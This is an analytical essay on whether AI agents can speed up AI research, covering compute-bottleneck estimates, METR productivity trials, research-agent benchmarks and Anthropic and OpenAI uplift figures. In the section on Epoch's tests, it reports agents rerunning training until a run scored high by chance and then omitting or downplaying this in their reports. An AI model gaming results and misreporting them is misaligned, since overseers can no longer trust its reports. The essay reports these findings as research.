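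By this measure, experiments have become more expensive, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies still shifted spending from wages to computing, as one would expect if researchers can do little without experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the firm also runs more experiments.

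The first version therefore sets no upper limit on research speed, while under the second, research can hardly accelerate without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that under the second version, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. They doubt this, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

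Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu's 2.58 falls to 1.49 if they leave out the years before 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices another way. They describe all their checks as agreeing with the main result, although 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. The difference hardly matters in practice, because an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights still allows research to go more than 300 times as fast.

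The second estimate has a worse problem. Companies don't publish their research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the estimate was meant to measure what happens when they are scarce. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the result depends on how headcounts, which include sales and operations staff, changed with prices.

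Denain and Wu's later figures imply that the rest of OpenAI's R&D used about nine times as much compute as the final runs. An error of that size would not matter if it stayed constant for ten years, but nobody has shown that it did.

Whitfill and Wu have a good argument against their first version. If raw computing power were what mattered, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it fell sharply, from 2.58 to −0.10. That is a reason to distrust the first estimate, though not much reason to believe the second, given the data behind it.

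### Gains that appear only in large training runs

A shortage of chips could also hold back progress if a firm needs large training runs to benefit from its discoveries at all. Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had produced that gain.

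Researchers replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so their benefits partly overlap.

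But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Extending the measured curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, which is less than the paper's earlier version suggested. More than ten of those doublings come from the transformer and DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. The rule's benefit also grows with the size of the training run.

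The apparent speed of software progress therefore depends on which model it is measured against. If a firm trained larger and larger transformers for years and never had a new idea, its software would seem to become 63% more efficient every year compared with the LSTM, but wouldn't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

The 3,360-fold total depends on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's curve falls. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and they covered methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

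Epoch AI's essay on software progress works out what these results imply for a firm that automates its research. Growth models credit researchers with gains that may have come from bigger training runs, which makes the returns parameter r look too high. But its author thinks software has been improving faster than those models assume, which would raise r. Overall, he considers an intelligence explosion on existing chips less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

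His main doubt concerns data. Capabilities rose in the year before he wrote although training compute hardly grew, and better data explains this more easily than larger training runs do. Automated researchers might be able to keep improving the data, for example by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a firm evidently can make a better model without a larger final training run. But OpenAI's R&D compute budget was growing at the time, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Nobody knows whether OpenAI could have made GPT-5 with fewer experiments.

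### Getting more out of the same chips

Tom Davidson gives the fullest reply to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that a firm with abundant labour would use its chips differently. It could try ideas on smaller models, choose its experiments much more carefully, speed up the code at every level and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear.

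Stopping failing tests early could by itself save a lot of computation. Suppose nine ideas in ten fail, and the firm learns to recognise a failure a quarter of the way through. The average test then takes about a third of the computation of a full one, so the same chips can test three times as many ideas. Denain and Wu note that research uses chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. Careful checking by AI workers could catch many bugs before they waste a run. Each of these savings has a limit, but a washing-machine factory has no equivalent savings, which is why Davidson distrusts estimates from manufacturing.

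Those estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas AI researchers might be faster and better as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers in a survey Davidson cites were asked to imagine that everyone at their company was as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast.

Davidson also points out that more efficient software lets a firm run more experiments with the same computing power. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation, the firm can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the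 total supply of AI chips, yet progress didn't slow down.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this reply. If much of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs, progress could have continued even while the shortage of near-frontier experiments held researchers back. A firm with no new chips wouldn't have that growth to offset the shortage.

Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and fairly implausible that the limit is below thirtyfold. He therefore guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, based on talking to researchers and thinking through what they could do, not on a measurement. He adds that the exact value makes little difference at first, but it may matter sooner than he suggests. With 100 times as much labour, the lower and upper ends of his range give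 speedups of 6 and 10 times. With 1,000 times as much, which is close to what Davidson and Houlden assume, they give 10 and 32 times.

He puts the chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year, with no new hardware, at 10% to 40%. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, that growth would take five years, so the acceleration factor would be 5. Epoch AI's essay differs from him much more on the mechanism than on the odds. It predicts strong bottlenecks but still gives almost the same event a chance of about 15%.

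### A company with slower staff

People who expect computing power to be the bottleneck believe that much better researchers would help only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), test this intuition by asking how much a company would lose if its researchers were fewer, slower and less able. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, 10 million H100s running for a year.

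| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | No better than today's median | As at a leading company | Like the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical firm whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring at least a tenfold gain. Their best guess is 20-fold. They think it would then be hard to avoid at least three years of overall AI progress in one year.

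The argument works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, which the sceptic denies. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, a firm with a hundredth of the labour would work 27 times more slowly, while a firm with a hundred times the labour would work only 3.7 times as fast. The two factors are equal only when the elasticity is 1. So a sceptic can consistently think that SlowCorp would be hopeless and AutomatedCorp only moderately better than NormalCorp.

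Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and compare it to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much water barely improves it. They answer that nobody has a good reason to think today's researchers happen to be at the point where more help stops being useful. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same argument about their own laboratories, and would be wrong to conclude that human speed would hardly help them. Research compute has also grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, and AI kept progressing throughout.

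One commenter on *Slow corporations* pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher and would not know how to use them, because laboratories have developed their methods with far fewer chips per researcher. A company that had always had slow staff would have automated far more of its testing. Comparing NormalCorp with a SlowCorp that appears overnight therefore exaggerates how much slow staff would hold back progress.

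Another commenter said that the growth in computing power since AlexNet proves little if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, since their number hasn't grown. In reply, someone suggested that AutomatedCorp could set a smaller frontier by designing its methods for training runs a thousandth of the largest size it could manage. It could then run many more experiments near that scale. It would lose a little over four years' worth of software progress, but a firm running 20 times as fast would soon make that up. This would work only if researchers could still learn what they need to know from small models, which one commenter doubted.

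### Rationing computing power on purpose

In their Epoch AI essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. They suggest testing how software progress changes when researchers are short of computing power.

A company could run such a test without waiting for automated researchers. In the production function, how much each chip contributes depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so a team with its usual staff and a hundredth of its usual compute matches a firm with a hundred times as many researchers and no new chips. The company could give similar teams very different compute budgets for several months and compare how much each improved the training method. If labour and compute have equal weights,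 a team with a hundredth of its usual compute should make about 2% of its usual progress if the elasticity is 0.5, 4% if it is 0.7, 10% if it is 1 and 30% if it is 2.

The teams would need time to change how they work, or the test would repeat the mistake of putting SlowCorp in a world not built for it. The company would also have to test the teams' best ideas in large runs afterwards, at its own expense, because otherwise a team could do well with ideas that work only on small models. The cut would have to be severe, because at half the usual budget the same four elasticities predict between 67% and 73% of normal progress, and ordinary luck in research would easily hide a difference that small.

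## Controlled tests of AI doing research work

Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment would change a team's computing power while keeping its staff the same. Most published experiments vary the use of AI instead. Researchers set a task, decide in advance how to measure the result, and compare people working with AI against people working without it, or an AI working alone against a human expert.

### Programmers with and without AI

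METR ran the best-known of these experiments between February and June 2025, with models that are now well out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task with equal probability. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

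The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, so the result may not apply to people working on unfamiliar or brand-new code. The finding that has held up best is that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which staff estimate how much it helps.

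METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

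Both later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that its figures understate the gain, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further.

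Holding back even a few tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three. The total falls from 20 hours to 13.2, a saving of 34%. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, the estimated overall speedup rose from 6% to about 20%.

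Coding agents also make it hard for developers to say how long a task took, because they can set an agent to work and turn to something else. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable for these reasons. METR is considering fixed tasks, shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. An AI company could order some of its own staff to work without AI, but it would lose whatever AI contributes to their work during the trial.

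### A race to speed up training code

Many tests score what an AI produces without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correctness. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

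Anthropic warns against concluding from this result that it can train its models 52 times as fast, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing has presumably removed most of the obvious waste from its main training code, so it has much less to gain.

Running the code is also only part of a research project. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a fraction p of the work goes s times as fast, then:

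overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose running small experiments takes up a fifth of a project's time, and people spend the rest planning, checking and writing up. Code that runs four times as fast, the human result, makes the whole project 1.18 times as fast. Claude's code, which runs 52 times as fast, makes it 1.24 times as fast, only about 6% faster than with the human code. Anthropic has run into the same limit. Claude now writes so much of its code that the company has trouble reviewing it quickly enough.

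### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has also given agents problems that require more than rewriting code. In April 2026 it reported on Claude agents that looked for ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

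Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, another AI checked its code for cheating, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents could read and build on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

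The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on just one benchmark. Each benchmark counted by the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. An agent that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 0.33.

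The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

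The agents had an advantage because they could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers each had to submit an idea without trying it first. If all the methods were equally good and luck typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 would score about eight points too high, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, about three points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't regard the result as a direct comparison.

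The test of whether agents need human direction was fairer. In 30 runs the agents started from a human's idea, and in 30 others they chose their own. Both groups did about equally well. For problems like these, trying many methods seems to make up for a lack of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. But human researchers had done much of the thinking, since all the agents started from a survey of published work and mostly stayed close to it. On the problem of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods built on the same known technique.

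In another test, closer to what an AI company does, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an audit of all ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, and Anthropic's training had to address far more than ten problems.

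### Research questions without a score

Much research has no score to aim for. One way to test AI on it is to submit AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. But reviewers' decisions are erratic. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had separate committees judge the same papers. The results implied that a second review would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. An AI developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

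Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the tables given to a model no longer resemble those it was trained on. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 for model use, and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

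One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, needing help with only one software bug. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to the human researchers' first ideas, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent used weak tests to rule out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time writing a paper that claimed no method of that kind would work. One of the human researchers called this conclusion "a huge leap".

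AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later found, and in 15 rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, a company might use their verdicts to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would have approved a good one.

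Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same faults, but this agent spent its whole model budget in a little over two days. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's organisers were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The agents also had far less time than the original researchers, who took months. Still, an agent that stops with half its budget left probably wouldn't have done much better with a larger one.

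### Newer tests, from August to November 2026

A clear score doesn't help an agent that can't find a better method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a model. The agents had to match self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They had never seen the paper and had no internet access.

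GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after Epoch's researchers adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the result may understate the AI research ability available to Anthropic's own staff.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Both acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate the results, but Sol omitted the reruns from its report and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Chen and colleagues had caught agents doing the same thing, though in fewer than 2% of attempts. A researcher who can't trust a report has to check the work, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

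GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better but still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out. This is compatible with the competent engineering Kirgis and colleagues observed, because getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a new method to work as well as it can.

Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with the automated alignment researchers. Those agents began with small models that had plenty of room for improvement, whereas Epoch's agents had to beat a training method that was already strong. A leading company's own methods are more like the one Epoch's agents had to beat.

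*FrontierCS 2* (2026) is a benchmark of 48 computer-science tasks. In each task, agents receive a published paper's code with the part that contained the new idea deleted, and try to outperform the original. On 32 of the tasks, at least one of the 12 agents succeeded, and none did on the other 16. That is impressive, but the papers were public, so some of the models may have learned the answers in training.

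*FrontierPhysics* (2026) found that AI agents had weaknesses similar to those seen in the NeurIPS test. It tested 22 models on 56 projects that 42 physicists had drawn from their own research. In each project, an agent had to carry out the work from reading the literature to writing a paper. The best model succeeded in 46 of 168 attempts. The leading models knew enough physics and made few mistakes in execution, but their reasoning lacked rigour and they lacked an expert's intuition.

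A much larger experiment let agents choose their own hypotheses. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks, with people setting only the topics and budgets. Each agent typically produced one study, mostly about language models with at most 14 billion parameters. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of similar human papers.

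The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a test in which two AI judges compared 202 of the AI agents' studies with human papers, without knowing which were which. On average, the agents scored higher out of ten for experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00), while people scored higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05). The lead on rigour may not mean much, because the experiment also showed that AI reviewers who read only a paper's text missed errors they found when they ran its code.

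### How much of a firm's research has a score?

Agents do best when they can make many attempts using few resources and a computer can score each one. How much they would speed up a whole company's research depends on how much of the work meets these conditions. By Amdahl's law, if half of it does and AI cuts the time for that half to zero, the research goes at most twice as fast. If the share is 80%, the limit is five times as fast. A shortage of chips would lower either limit.

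Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise, because most of the efficiency gain they found came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. But they didn't test improvements in training data, where small fixes may matter more. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

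AI's research taste may also be improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, each just before the researcher took a wrong turn, and had various models suggest the next step. A separate Claude judged the suggestions, knowing how each session ended. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming every decision resembles one of these two groups, following the model would beat following the researcher only if at least about two-thirds of researchers' choices were wrong turns. A researcher who already suspects a dead end might still find the model's advice useful.

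Tests of agents working alone also leave out most of the ways a company would use them. An experienced researcher could have told the persona agent on its first day that its hand-picked data were too narrow, and the agent could have spent the rest of the week on better experiments. METR's trials combine people with AI, but they cover ordinary programming done outside AI companies.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues warn that hard-to-check research may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a company falsely confident that its AI is safe. The company is more likely to notice that an idea for making models more capable is mistaken, though perhaps only after an expensive training run.

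Longer experiments would also slow the agents down. Chen and colleagues' agents could test 150 methods in two days because each training run took about half an hour. The researchers expect slower progress on problems that appear only when an AI works for days at a time. If each trial took a week, five agents working in parallel would need about seven months to test the same 150 methods.

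## What AI companies report about their own speed

Only AI companies can measure what happens when their researchers use AI all day on problems they chose themselves, which tests with a fixed task can't show. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this. Most of the figures count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, and inferring the speed of AI progress from them takes several steps.

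### Claude's share of the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes and some of the remaining code comes from other programs rather than people.

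The amount of code per engineer is more informative about speed than the share Claude writes. If Claude typed exactly what engineers would have typed, in the same time, its share would reach 100% without anyone finishing sooner. At Anthropic, code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. If Claude wrote at least 80% of the code in that last quarter, all other code came to at most 1.6 times the earlier level, so nearly all of the increase came from Claude.

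Anthropic presents the eightfold rise as an increase in the typical engineer's output. Kwa, the METR researcher who used the figure to estimate researcher uplift, says it is an average, calculated by dividing the total code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. A few very heavy users could account for much of the rise.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa's simplest model allows for the part of the job that isn't coding:

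researcher uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of working time that people spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. He says that β is quite uncertain and that a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers used to spend a quarter of their time coding, the uplift is 1.7, and it exceeds 2 only if they spent more than a third.

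This model gives coding and other work an elasticity of substitution of 1. Kwa also tried other values, while keeping the eightfold rise in code and the 50% starting share:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
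| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for the rest of the job, people spend less time coding, so AI must make each hour of coding enormously more productive for them to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speedup per hour is enough if code is a good substitute, because people then spend nearly all their time on it. Kwa considers the top row implausible because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend under 4% of their time on code. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how its staff divide their time.

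All these rows assume every line of code is equally useful. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code for a large training run, so Kwa built another version with a different speedup for each, such as 22.6 times for low-stakes code and 2.8 times for high-stakes code. This lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. But he doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

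Much of the extra code may also be barely worth having. Kwa's colleagues at METR now make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Anthropic reports a more useful example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says it wouldn't have done the work without Claude, so the fixes did not bring its research forward by anything like four years.

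Nate Rush, another METR researcher, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in Kwa's simplest formula. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. He notes that he assumed AI gives no help outside coding. If it made the other work 1.3 times as productive, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The code figures seem compatible with an uplift of anywhere from about 1.5 to 3, and only Anthropic has the data to narrow that range.

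### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI coding does not increase. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour speed to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 in labour speed makes research 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

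That fits what Anthropic said in April 2026, when it released details of Claude Mythos Preview. It said AI's contribution was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its overall pace, with the gains mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and computing power keeps growing as before, then making software research 1.8 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that a year brings roughly as much progress as 17 months did before.

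Someone also has to check the code. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a day writing code and one hour reviewing it. Eight times as much code would need eight hours of review, the whole working day. To keep up, Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change first. Judging by a test on past changes, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai, leaving people to find the rest.

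### What employees think AI is worth

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their threshold calculation. In Kwa's simplest formula, writing eight times as much code would produce a fourfold gain only if staff were also twice as productive at everything else. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown how badly developers can misjudge AI's effect on their productivity. When METR surveyed a wider range of engineers and researchers, their average estimate was around twofold, according to Kwa.

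METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in a May 2026 review. Anthropic had used the survey in its February risk report to support its claim that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because few people took part and the framing and answer options were poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

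OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That question is harder to answer with a flattering guess. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, as a separate choice, 30% of its computing power.

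Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, so the agents add the equivalent of two-thirds more staff. Under Greenblatt's rule, the second answer implies that agents make research about 1.2 times as fast, just enough to offset losing 30% of compute. Both figures are far below a fourfold gain. But the choice was hypothetical, and three months may be too short for a team to feel the full loss of its colleagues or chips.

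In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred their newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024 (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). The result does not show how much more they valued the model.

### Work that AI leads or finishes alone

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude can lead. On its automation index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Infobae explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Every task measured had some supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index could be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own abilities.

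Suppose the index is accurate and the 26% is a share of working time. If Claude cut the human time on those tasks to zero, the whole job would go 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law, a 35% gain in speed rather than 26%. Time spent supervising Claude would reduce that gain, and Claude's help with the other 74% of the work would increase it.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and the success rates it has quoted are for shorter tasks. In the six months before the announcement, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful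 tasks of four to eight hours.

By November agents needed less help. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks they completed without any rose from 23% to 46%, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%, according to OpenAI. The rates depend heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
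| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Success rates like these can save only a modest amount of time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start again whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes 2.8 hours, which is hardly an improvement. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. The gain would be larger if failed attempts contained something useful or if the researcher did other work while the agent ran.

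Some of the increase may be due to a change in which tasks staff give to agents, a possibility OpenAI warns about. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the rates in the table would give an overall success rate of 36%. If monitoring grew to three-fifths, the overall rate would rise to 57% with no change in the agents. OpenAI's September figures also came from an AI classifier and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

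Anthropic reports a much higher rate, 76% on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded without corrections. The two companies sort tasks differently and use different judges, so the gap between 76% and 35% is weak evidence of whose agents are better.

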